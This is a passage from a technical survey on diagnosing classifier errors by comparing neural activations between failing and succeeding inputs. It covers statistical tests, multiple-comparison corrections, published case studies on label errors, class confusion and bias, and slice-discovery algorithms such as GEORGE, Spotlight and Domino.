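The most direct solution keeps the whole distribution. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents a tool that draws a horizontal bar for each neuron, divided into ranges of activation. The more of a class's images fall into a range, the more opaque that part of the bar. Users can sort the neurons by median activation or by the difference between two classes' medians. Sorting by medians would not bring out the neurons in the example, because the usual median of the failures is also 3. However, the two separate dark patches in each bar would be easy to see.

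Park and colleagues describe an imagined analyst who uses the tool on an image of a cat. Changing a single pixel makes the network classify it as a dog. The altered image's activations are far from those of most dog images, while an unaltered cat image's activations are within the usual range for cats. The analyst wonders whether such a gap could reveal attacks in general. One pair of images is not enough to tell. Comparing only means would not have led the analyst to this question, because a mean doesn't show which values are unusual for a class.

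Analysts can also compare distributions numerically. Mehta and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare distributions of how often each neuron is the most active. The measure compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They chose it over the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and can be infinite when a neuron's count is zero.

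A more compact summary is a neuron's frequency of activation, which is the share of a group's inputs for which the neuron exceeds a threshold. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) turns this frequency into a yes or no by including a neuron in a speech sound's pattern if it is active in more than a set percentage of the moments labelled with that sound. Further conditions, such as the speaker being female, are easy to add. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (2019) keeps the frequencies and uses them to compare classes.

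For each class, *Summit* counts the images in which each feature map is among the most active. A simple version selects a fixed number of feature maps per image, but this includes weak maps when one map dominates and, when many maps are about equally active, leaves most of them out. The preferred version scales each image's values to add up to 1 and selects the largest until they reach 3% of the total, so the number of maps varies with the image.

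Frequencies are less sensitive than means to a few extreme inputs, but they depend on the threshold. In the two-cluster example, a threshold of 4 gives 50% for failures and 0% for successes, but a threshold of 1 reverses the order, giving 50% and 100%. Frequencies also ignore how far an activation exceeds the threshold, so activations of 7 and 70 count the same.

Distributions and frequencies describe one neuron at a time, so they can miss combinations. Each neuron has the same distribution whether half the failures produce [6, 0] and half [0, 6], or half produce [6, 6] and half [0, 0]. Covariance, the average product of two neurons' deviations from their means, distinguishes these cases. It is −9 in the first, where one neuron is active instead of the other, and +9 in the second, where they rise and fall together.

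Mehta and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such relations matter. They modelled the activations of a digit classifier's last hidden layer as a set of clusters and used the model to pick images likely to be near the boundary between classes. When they constrained each cluster to spread equally in all directions, a sample of about 500 images contained 11 that were misclassified. When they estimated a full covariance for each cluster, the number rose to 48.

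A covariance matrix is a much larger summary than a mean. For a layer of 512 neurons, the mean has 512 numbers and the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Forty failures are far too few to estimate all of these entries reliably, so for small groups an analyst would have to restrict the covariance to a handful of neurons or first compress the layer to a few dimensions.

### Testing whether a difference is real

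Any two groups of inputs will differ somewhat, even if they are divided at random, so the analyst needs to know how large a difference is and whether chance could have produced it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, report that practitioners usually look for the features behind a behaviour by ranking them on correlations, differences between class means or feature-by-feature tests. They stress that these scores are observational, so they do not show what changing a feature's activity would do.

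Cohen's *d* measures the size of a difference. It divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups, pooled over both:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/*s*, where *s*² = ((*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2).

The subscripted *m*, *s* and *n* are each group's mean, standard deviation and size. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by the spread makes neurons comparable even if one ranges up to 100 and another only up to 1.

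Welch's *t* measures how strong the evidence for a difference is. It divides the same difference by its standard error:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Unlike the older Student's *t*-test, Welch's *t*-test does not assume that the two groups have the same spread, so it suits comparisons between a few failures with widely varying activations and many successes with similar ones. The *p*-value, calculated from *t*, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same mean.

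The effect size *d* and the *t*-statistic can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the mean activations of two groups differ by 0.1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so that *d* is 0.1. With 50 inputs in each group, *t* is 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. With 5,000 in each, *t* is 5, which is very strong evidence, but *d* is still 0.1. A large test set makes almost any difference statistically significant, so the analyst should report both *d* and *t*.

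Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied the full procedure to GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61 and succeeded on 239. For each prompt, they recorded 24,576 sparse autoencoder features from one layer, averaged over the last three tokens. They then computed each feature's mean for failures and for successes, and compared the two groups using Welch's *t* and Cohen's *d*.

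With so many features tested, a threshold of *p* < 0.05 would be expected to mark about 1,229 as significant even if none of them really differed between the groups. Several corrections exist, and they differ in strictness. Suppose five tests give the *p*-values 0.008, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30.

| Method | Rule | Significant results |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Compare each *p*-value with 0.05 | 4 |
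| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *p*-value that is at most 0.05 × its rank/5; accept it and all smaller ones | 3 |
| Holm–Bonferroni | Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on; stop at the first failure | 2 |
| Bonferroni | Compare each with 0.05/5 | 1 |

The Bonferroni and Holm–Bonferroni methods limit the probability of any false positive to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it detects more real differences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm–Bonferroni because they planned to interpret every significant feature by hand, and each false positive would have wasted effort or suggested a false explanation.

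After correction, 146 features remained significant, and 105 features had a *d* above 0.8 or below −0.8. About 96% of all features had a *d* between −0.2 and 0.2. The feature with the largest effect averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, with a *d* of 2.93 and a *t* of 11.4.

That *d* needs careful interpretation because it uses a pooled standard deviation. The two statistics imply that the feature's standard deviation was about 6.9 among the failures and 1.7 among the successes. The pooled value is only about 3.4 because there are four times as many successes. Using the failures' standard deviation alone, the difference would be about 1.5 standard deviations. The feature also did not activate on 19 of the 61 failures, so its high average describes only some of them.

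Some analysts skip the significance threshold and keep a fixed number of top-ranked units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and keeps the 1% of units with the largest Welch's *t*. It first takes absolute values of the activations, so −3 and 3 count as equally strong and do not cancel out. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks features by Cohen's *d* and keeps the top 100, whose average *d* ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the models and data sets tested. Other measures, including how often a feature is active, gave similar results. Keeping a fixed number always selects some units, even if the groups do not differ. The effect sizes of the selected units are also likely to be overestimated, because a unit can rank highly partly by luck. Measuring them again on new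 inputs corrects for this.

Shuffling the group labels is an alternative that makes fewer assumptions about how activations are distributed. The analyst randomly reassigns the labels "failure" and "success", keeping the group sizes the same, and recomputes the difference. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how large a difference arises by chance. For example, if three failures have activations of 7, 8 and 9 and three successes have 1, 2 and 3, there are 20 ways to label three of the six inputs as failures. Only the real labelling gives the failures a mean as high as 8, so the one-sided *p*-value is 1/20.

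Shuffling can also correct for the number of neurons tested. In each round, the analyst records the largest absolute *t* across all neurons. A neuron in the real comparison counts as significant if its absolute *t* exceeds the recorded value in at least 95% of the rounds. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the fact that many neurons behave alike. Inputs that belong together, such as several moments from one recording, have to keep a common label during the shuffle, or the test will treat them as independent evidence.

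Krug's groups of randomly chosen faces serve a similar purpose. In an early layer of the image network, women's and men's profiles deviated from the average about as much as those of random groups, but in a deeper layer they deviated clearly more. Krug judged this mainly from the colours of the pictures, without a formal test.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a difference is larger than chance, but not whether it is related to what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found "active" regions in the salmon's brain. The paper reproduces this mistake with an untrained version of the language model BERT, whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews,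 some of the model's averaged activations correlated at *p* < 0.05 with whether the review was positive.

Correcting for multiple tests removes those correlations, but it does not address a second result in the same experiment, in which a simple classifier trained on the random model's activations predicted the sentiment better than chance. Activations depend on the words in the input even when the weights are random, and positive and negative reviews use different words. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If failures and successes differ as much in the copy as in the trained network, the difference probably comes from the inputs and not from anything the network learned.

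## What have group comparisons revealed about errors in image and text classifiers?

A statistical test can show that a network's activations differ between two groups, but the analyst still has to work out which fault the difference indicates. Some researchers have checked such diagnoses by planting an error in the data and looking for signs of it in the activations. Others have studied natural errors, which arise without tampering. A few published examples describe only an imagined user.

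### Planted label errors

*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* reports two experiments with planted errors. It shows each group's centred profile as a topographic activation map, with similarly active neurons close together. Red marks above-average activity and blue marks below-average. The researchers spread the neurons evenly because gaps would make some coloured regions look too large. Every map uses the same arrangement of neurons, so similar maps mean similar profiles.

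Both experiments used a small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The researchers split each of ten classes into correct and wrong groups according to the test labels and averaged 200 random images per group.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on correctly labelled pictures of clothing, then changed the label of 90% of the T-shirts in the test set to "trouser". When the network correctly recognised one of these T-shirts, its answer counted as an error. The wrong group for "trouser" therefore consisted mostly of T-shirts, and its map closely resembled the map of the correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the false labels. But real trousers mistaken for T-shirts could also produce similar activations, so an analyst would have to look at some of the pictures to see whether the labels or the network were wrong.

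In the other experiment, the researchers changed the label of 90% of the handwritten zeros in the training set to "one" and left the test set unchanged. A network trained this way tends to classify zeros as ones. The maps of the correctly and wrongly classified zeros were very similar. This makes sense because the false labels did not depend on how a zero looked, so the network had no visual difference to learn between the relabeled zeros and the rest.

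The same similarity appeared for sneakers and ankle boots in the clothing experiment, although nobody had changed their labels. If a network cannot separate two classes, their images produce nearly the same activations, and tiny differences determine how each image is classified. Correctly and wrongly classified sneakers then have similar activations, just as the zeros do. The direction of the errors can help distinguish this fault from false labels. The false labels taught the network to call zeros ones, but not the reverse, whereas a network that can't separate two classes will often confuse them in both directions. Checking a sample of the training labels would be more conclusive.

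These experiments show that large label errors can leave a visible trace in a simple network. They provide little evidence about small ones, since the planted errors affected nearly a whole class and the researchers knew where to look. Other classes also produced striking maps. For example, correctly and incorrectly classified "bag" pictures differed strongly, though no one had planted an error in that class. The paper suggests that in a realistic model, such a difference would mean that the class's test pictures differ from its training pictures.

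### Natural label errors

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, found a naturally occurring label error in ImageNet. Their tool reduces each feature map to a single number and plots images with similar activations close together. They ran 50 pictures labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, through the image classifier InceptionV3. In several later layers, the pictures formed two clusters, one of which contained tigers.

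Pictures in a class can also form two clusters when their labels are correct. Pictures of oxen split into muskoxen and bulls, and pictures of bison split into cold and hot surroundings. In both cases the network had picked up a distinction that the labels ignore. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues used these splits to add two classes to the network and retrained its last layer, and its accuracy stayed the same.

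### Predicting which classes a network confuses

Two classes may produce similar activations because the network has trouble telling them apart. In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020) used this idea to predict natural errors without labels. Their tool, DeepInspect, groups images by predicted class. For each class, it calculates the share of images that push each neuron's activation above 0.5, then measures the Euclidean distance between each pair of classes' lists of shares. A short distance suggests that the network may confuse the two classes.

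Tian and colleagues checked the predictions by counting the network's errors on labelled test images. They treated two classes as truly confused if their error rate was more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs. In COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, 178 of the 3,160 pairs met this threshold.

By default, DeepInspect flags pairs whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that the network confuses, and recall is the share of confused pairs that the tool flags.

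| Data set | Precision, default | Precision, random choice | Recall, default | Precision, top 1% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 35.0% | 5.6% | 77.5% | 100% |
| COCO with gender labels | 32.7% | 5.2% | 82.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 26.1% | 5.7% | 71.8% | 79.6% |
| imSitu (pictures of activities) | 45.3% | 5.7% | 16.5% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet | 5.4% | 1.3% | 61.7% | 21.5% |

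The paper's reported precision of 72.6% is the average of the last column, so it applies only to the pairs the tool ranks as most suspicious. With the default setting, most warnings on these five data sets were false alarms. On ImageNet, DeepInspect flagged 73,971 pairs, of which 4,014 were truly confused. Precision was higher, between 40% and 62.5%, for three small networks with ten classes each. The tool beat random choice throughout, so it can help an analyst decide which classes to examine first.

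This kind of prediction may not require activations. Tian and colleagues also compared classes by the weights of the network's last layer. This gave worse results on most data sets, but on ImageNet, precision for the top 1% of pairs was 31.9%, against 21.5% with activations. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) also used last-layer weights in *Semantic Depth Matters* to measure how similar a vision network's classes are. They found that these similarities match the network's errors more closely when the network has learned a deeper hierarchy of categories.

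Two classes can also have similar activations because their objects often appear in the same picture. For COCO, Tian and colleagues found a correlation as strong as 0.96 between DeepInspect's distances and how often two labels occur together. A photograph of a keyboard and a mouse counts towards both classes, which makes their activations more alike even if the network recognises both objects correctly. But the frequent pairing may itself cause errors. The network predicted a mouse in a photograph that showed only a keyboard.

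Tian and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by downloading 105 pictures that showed objects from confused pairs on their own, adding them to the training data and retraining the network. The rate at which it predicted both a baseball bat and a baseball glove when only one was present fell from 0.23 to 0.16. The result is promising but preliminary, because they did not compare this network with one retrained on 105 other pictures.

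DeepInspect also looks for bias, meaning that a network treats two classes differently in relation to a third. If Δ is the distance between two classes, the bias between *a* and *b* with respect to *c* is

bias(*a*, *b*, *c*) = |Δ(*c*, *a*) − Δ(*c*, *b*)| / (Δ(*c*, *a*) + Δ(*c*, *b*)).

For example, if "surfboard" is at a distance of 2 from "man" and 6 from "woman", the bias is 4/8, or 0.5. The tool averages this score over the possible third classes. On average, 66.8% of the top 1% of pairs had truly unequal error rates. With the default setting, precision ranged from 35.3% to 66.7%.

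Some of the natural errors fit the everyday meaning of bias. The COCO network associated skiing, snowboarding and surfing with men, and classified women in such pictures as men. But one of the highest scores on ImageNet, for Eskimo dogs and rapeseed with respect to Siberian huskies, doesn't reflect unfairness. The network confuses huskies with Eskimo dogs and not with rapeseed. A high score means that similarities are unequal, and a person has to judge whether they should be equal.

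### Following confusion through the layers

DeepInspect can identify a confused pair of classes but doesn't explain the confusion. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAPHIC, a method that shows how confusion develops from layer to layer. It trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations to reproduce the network's final answers, then tests the classifier on new images to produce a confusion matrix for that layer. GRAPHIC draws the matrix as a graph of classes, with arrows from each true class to the classes it is mistaken for, and groups classes that are often confused with each other.

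The errors in this study occurred naturally. The main network, ResNet-50, reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-100. In one of its earlier layers, flatfish were often mistaken for men, but not the reverse. Fröhlich and colleagues looked at the pictures and found the reason: many show anglers holding up their catch. Other researchers had already reported this problem with the data set, so the example also checks the analysis against a known answer.

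Maples and oaks were another commonly confused pair. The maples in the data set often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks are green. Fröhlich and colleagues suspected that the network relied on colour, so they recoloured five pictures of each tree. The network then correctly classified one maple that it had misclassified as an oak, and recolouring the oaks consistently lowered its score for "oak". This is better evidence than a visual comparison because only the colour changed, although ten pictures is a small sample.

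Some of the network's errors came from unclear labels. The network often mixed up babies, boys, girls, men and women, so Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label the same pictures. These people made fewer errors than the network, but their errors followed similar patterns, particularly for babies, boys and girls. In a larger data set, Tiny ImageNet, the network often called convertibles sports cars, and many of the pictures labelled "sports car" do show convertibles. Retraining would not fix errors like these unless someone first made the labels clearer.

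Which classes a network confuses also depends on how long it has trained. After one pass through the training data, ResNet-50 was 3% accurate and predicted a few classes, such as "computer keyboard", far too often. When Fröhlich and colleagues changed the order of the training images but kept the same starting weights, the network overpredicted different classes. Confusion in a barely trained network may therefore reflect the order of its training data more than any resemblance between classes.

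### Visual cues with two meanings

A network can also go wrong because it uses the same internal pattern for two unrelated things. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) found examples by grouping activations by similarity instead of by image label. The researchers ran one million ImageNet pictures through a classifier called InceptionV1 and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged the vectors on a flat surface, with similar ones close together, divided the surface into a grid and averaged the vectors in each square. For each average, they then generated a picture that would produce similar activations. The result is an activation atlas, a map of what the network has learned to detect. They also estimated which classes each average supports.

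To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues plotted the patterns that supported one class more than the other. One pattern that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but it also supported "baseball". The network apparently used the same detector for a shark's mouth and a baseball's red stitching. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

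Carter and colleagues found a similar overlap between the air tanks of scuba divers and steam locomotives. Noodles, which the network associated with woks, were less effective at changing its answer for a frying pan. In a larger test, they tried ten patches on 1,000 images of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, or 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each image.

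The researchers provoked these errors to test a weakness that the atlas had suggested; they did not plant them in the training data or find them in ordinary use. They tested only one network, and not every comparison of classes led to a working patch. The grid can also hide a weakness, because a square that is too large averages different patterns together.

### Differences between groups of faces

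Group comparisons can also reveal differences that might lead to errors later. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* compared the activations of VGG16, a network that developers often build into other image-recognition systems, across the seven race categories in FairFace. In the early layer examined, the race categories were clearly easier to tell apart than seven groups of randomly chosen faces. However, the activation map for Latino and Hispanic faces could be mistaken for that of a random group.

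*Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps* (Krug, Olson and Stober, 2023) extended the comparison to gender, age and a deeper layer. In the deeper layer, the maps for Black and Indian faces were very similar, as were those for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino and Hispanic faces. The maps for White and Middle Eastern faces had no clear pattern, possibly because the network represents these faces more individually. Neighbouring age groups resembled each other, and the youngest and oldest differed most from the average. The differences were again stronger than those between random groups.

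The random groups make it unlikely that these differences are due to chance, but they don't show whether the network responds to skin colour, hair, lighting or something else that varies between the photographs. Neither study examined errors, since VGG16 was not making decisions about the people in the pictures. A system built on VGG16 may or may not reproduce the differences in its output, so *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* recommends using the maps to decide which biases to test for in the finished system.

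### Text classifiers

The earlier example of a classifier that mishandles "What is" questions comes from Kahng and colleagues. Before grouping these questions, their imagined user compares two correctly classified number questions with two misclassified ones and sees very different activations. The user then sees that the group's average activations are scattered, and trains new models that take longer phrases into account. The example includes no results from the new models, so it illustrates a way of working but is not evidence that the diagnosis was right.

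Another imagined user, who works on a ranking model, notices that many neurons have activations close to zero for every group. The user concludes that the model has more neurons than it needs and trains smaller versions, some of which perform better.

Kahng and colleagues also observed three users at Facebook, two software engineers and a data scientist, in hour-long sessions that included exploring their own models and data with ACTIVIS. The data scientist noticed that some neurons were never active and that some very different texts produced unexpectedly similar activations. These observations prompted a decision to change the training settings, but the paper does not report the outcome. One engineer found that some words produced strong activations while others that had seemed just as important did not. The sessions show that people can form hypotheses with the tool, but not how often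 those hypotheses are correct.

Many of VGG16's feature maps showed no difference between groups of faces, but Krug and colleagues point out that some of these may respond to things that faces don't contain. An analyst should therefore try a wider range of inputs before removing neurons that seem inactive.

While designing ACTIVIS, Kahng and colleagues considered adding each neuron's variance and distribution to the group averages. Some researchers they consulted feared that these statistics could mislead users by missing patterns that involve many neurons at once. The team instead added a plot that shows each input as a dot and is designed to place inputs with similar activations close together. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues note that flattening activations into two dimensions often distorts distances, so inputs with similar activations may look far apart. Their tool therefore finds clusters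 in the original activations and outlines them on the plot.

A more recent approach groups texts by the sparse autoencoder features they activate. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that takes the texts that activate a feature and compares the classifier's answers on them with its answers on the whole data set. One feature correlated with a naturally occurring error, in which the classifier labelled science and technology articles as business. Some features had an obvious meaning, such as mentions of two Nintendo games consoles, but others were spurious or hard to interpret. An analyst can therefore use a feature linked to an error to choose which articles to read, but the feature may not explain why the classifier got them wrong.

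### Locating the fault

Finding where in a network an error arises is harder. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues asked nine graduate students to use their tool to trace confusing images back through the layers of InceptionV3 and find where the confusion faded. The students' answers varied widely. They also identified feature maps that seemed to mislead the network, but removing these did not change its performance. The researchers concluded that the tool can suggest a range of possible places but cannot pinpoint a faulty layer or feature map.

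*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) examines which part of an image classifier causes its errors. It divides the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into an answer. The study analysed 145 images that the network ResNet18 got wrong but CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, got right. It attributed 61 of these naturally occurring errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. The researchers then checked the method by planting faults in each part. The method attributed the resulting errors mainly to the part with the planted fault, as it should. This supports the overall counts, but the method may still have attributed some individual errors to the wrong part.

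Diagnoses are less reliable when they are based on few failures. Gopinath and colleagues looked for activation rules to identify four groups of images: cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly, and cars and trucks that it had misclassified. The rule for misclassified cars was based on only five training images, and its precision fell from 100% on the training data to 20% on new images. The rules for correctly classified cars and trucks were each based on more than 100 images, and their precision fell to about 59%.

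### Patterns and their possible causes

The same pattern of activations can have more than one cause, as the table shows.

| Observed pattern | Likely fault | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs labelled A but misclassified resemble correctly classified B | Test inputs from B have the label A | The network mistakes real A for B |
| Correctly and wrongly classified inputs of one class look alike | False labels in the training data | The network cannot separate the class from another |
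| One class forms two clusters | Some inputs have the wrong label | The class has two genuine subtypes |
| Two predicted classes have similar activations | The network confuses them | Their objects often appear together |
| The network mistakes A for B, but not B for A | Pictures of A often contain B | Training inputs from A have the label B |
| Groups of people have different profiles | Bias that may affect decisions | The difference does not affect the output |
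| Many neurons are inactive for every group | The network is too large or poorly trained | The test inputs lack what the neurons detect |

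## How can failing groups be found when nobody has labelled them?

An analyst who doesn't suspect that wire mesh matters will not write a filter for it, and the data set's metadata probably don't record it. A slice is a group of inputs that share one describable property, and an error slice is one on which the model does worse than average. Slice discovery is the automatic search for error slices that nobody has labelled. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes two leading algorithms as error-aware clustering, meaning that they group images with similar embeddings while taking the model's mistakes into account.

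A useful error slice is a group of inputs that share a property and have a high error rate. A random sample of misclassified birds does not qualify, despite its 100% error rate, because the pictures have nothing else in common. Pictures of herons qualify only if the model often misclassifies them. The search requires a trained model and inputs with known correct answers, preferably ones the model did not see in training. It does not require group labels.

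### A small example by hand

Suppose a classifier receives six pictures of herons, and the embedding of each picture is a single number. The pictures lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The classifier gets the pictures at 0, 4 and 5 wrong. The pictures at 4 and 5 show herons behind mesh, and the error at 0 is unrelated.

One way to account for errors is to give each picture a second coordinate, equal to *w* if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. *K*-means, a standard clustering method, then looks for the division into a chosen number of clusters that has the smallest total squared distance from the pictures to their cluster centres. For two clusters, the best division depends on *w*.

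| Division | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} | **4.0** | **5.3** | 9.3 | 37.3 |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} | 5.5 | 6.3 | **8.5** | 24.3 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {0, 4, 5} | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | **16.0** |

The 8.5, for example, is the sum of 5.0 from positions 0 to 3 (whose mean is 1.5), 0.5 from positions 4 and 5, and 3.0 from the first cluster's error coordinates (2, 0, 0 and 0).

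If the clustering ignores errors or gives them little weight, the mesh pictures share a cluster with a correctly classified neighbour. Raising the weight to 2 gives the mesh pictures their own cluster, but raising it to 5 groups all three errors together, including an unrelated one, which is no better than pooling all errors from the start.

The analyst then ranks the clusters, for instance by error rate times number of errors. With a weight of 2, the mesh cluster scores 1.00 × 2 = 2 and the other scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The mesh cluster's 100% error rate is not an estimate for mesh pictures in general, because the clustering used the errors to help draw the cluster's boundary.

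### Clustering the model's own activations

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed a method called GEORGE for classes that contain unlabelled subclasses. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier as usual and record its activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Take one class at a time and compress its activation vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
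3. Cluster the compressed vectors. To choose the number of clusters, compute each input's silhouette score, (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A high average score means that the clusters are compact and well separated.
4. Divide the clusters further to catch small groups, and discard divisions that look spurious.
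5. Train a new classifier to minimise its loss on whichever cluster it handles worst. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels.

Activations can be clustered without using the model's errors. But GEORGE can also use the component of each activation vector perpendicular to the boundary between classes, which is closely related to the loss.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on subclasses that they knew to be difficult. In the Waterbirds data set, 95% of water birds appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land, so a network can classify most of the birds correctly from the background alone. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, only 6% of the blond people are men. In the table, precision is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains.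 GEORGE reached at least these values in 80% of runs for the digit 8 and in every run for the other subclasses.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8, mostly removed from training | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |

The clusters captured most of each subclass, but three of the four consisted mainly of other images. An analyst who opened the cluster with the blond men would see mostly blond women. Retraining with the clusters still raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63% to 76% for Waterbirds and from 40% to 54% for CelebA.

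GEORGE also found a group that Sohoni and colleagues had not set out to test. Nearly half of the benign images in a skin cancer data set show a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE further split the benign images without a patch. In one cluster, at least 77% of the images came from patients who had needed a biopsy, compared with fewer than 7% in every other cluster. The classifier was worst at these cases, which doctors had also found hard to judge.

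GEORGE divides existing classes, so it cannot find a failure that affects several classes at once. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search the whole last hidden layer for one region with a high loss. A spotlight has a centre *μ* and a precision *τ*, and it gives input *i*, with activation vector *x*ᵢ, the weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − *τ*‖*x*ᵢ − *μ*‖², 0).

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 with distance. The algorithm adjusts *μ* and *τ* to maximise the weighted average loss while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum size *S*. Without this minimum, the spotlight could shrink onto the single input with the highest loss.

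In the heron example, let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A spotlight centred at 4.5 with *τ* = 1 gives the two mesh failures a weight of 0.75 each and everything else 0. Its average loss is 1, but its total weight is only 1.5, so a wider spotlight is needed if *S* is 2. With *τ* = 0.25, the correct picture at position 3 also receives some weight, which raises the total to 2.31 and lowers the average loss to 0.81.

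The algorithm finds further groups by reducing the loss of inputs in proportion to the weight they have already received, then searching again. D'Eon and colleagues tried minimum spotlight sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. Small spotlights contained too few inputs to show a pattern and large ones mixed several patterns, so they chose 2% for images and 5% for other data.

On a network that classified faces by gender, successive spotlights showed faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. On a classifier that judged whether product reviews were positive, the first spotlight consisted of Spanish reviews, which the classifier consistently called negative because it had learned only from English. Sorting the reviews by loss would have missed this group, because the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled.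 Results for a question-answering model and for chest X-rays were less clear. D'Eon and colleagues named the groups by looking at their contents, so each name is a hypothesis until someone tests the model on new inputs that fit it.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) noted that few of these methods cluster in a low-dimensional space, although clustering is generally easier there. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class and compresses them to two dimensions using scvis, a tool that biologists use to identify cell types. It rescales both dimensions to between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the network's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight *w*. This third dimension serves the same purpose as the error coordinate in the heron example, but it also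 distinguishes a narrow miss from a confident mistake.

PlaneSpot then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several bell-shaped clusters. It chooses the number of clusters that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion, *p* log *n* − 2 log *L*, where *n* is the number of inputs, *p* the number of parameters and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. An extra cluster must therefore lower the second term by more than its parameters raise the first. PlaneSpot then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. In tests with planted errors, Plumb and colleagues found that it matched and often outperformed earlier methods.

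### Clustering another model's embedding

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried adding the loss to the embedding as an extra coordinate, but this coordinate often had too little influence among hundreds of others. Their method, Domino, builds the errors into the mixture model instead. It also replaces the failing model's activations with an embedding from CLIP or a similar model that places images and text in one space.

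Domino assumes that each input belongs to one slice, and that each slice has its own typical embeddings, labels and predictions. Let *z*ᵢ be the embedding of input *i*, *y*ᵢ its label and *ŷ*ᵢ the model's prediction. Domino adjusts the slices to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*S*ⱼ) *P*(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) *P*(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^*γ* *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)^*γ*

where *P*(*S*ⱼ) is the share of inputs in slice *j*. The exponent *γ* controls how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. A low value favours groups that look alike, and a high value favours groups with the same kind of error.

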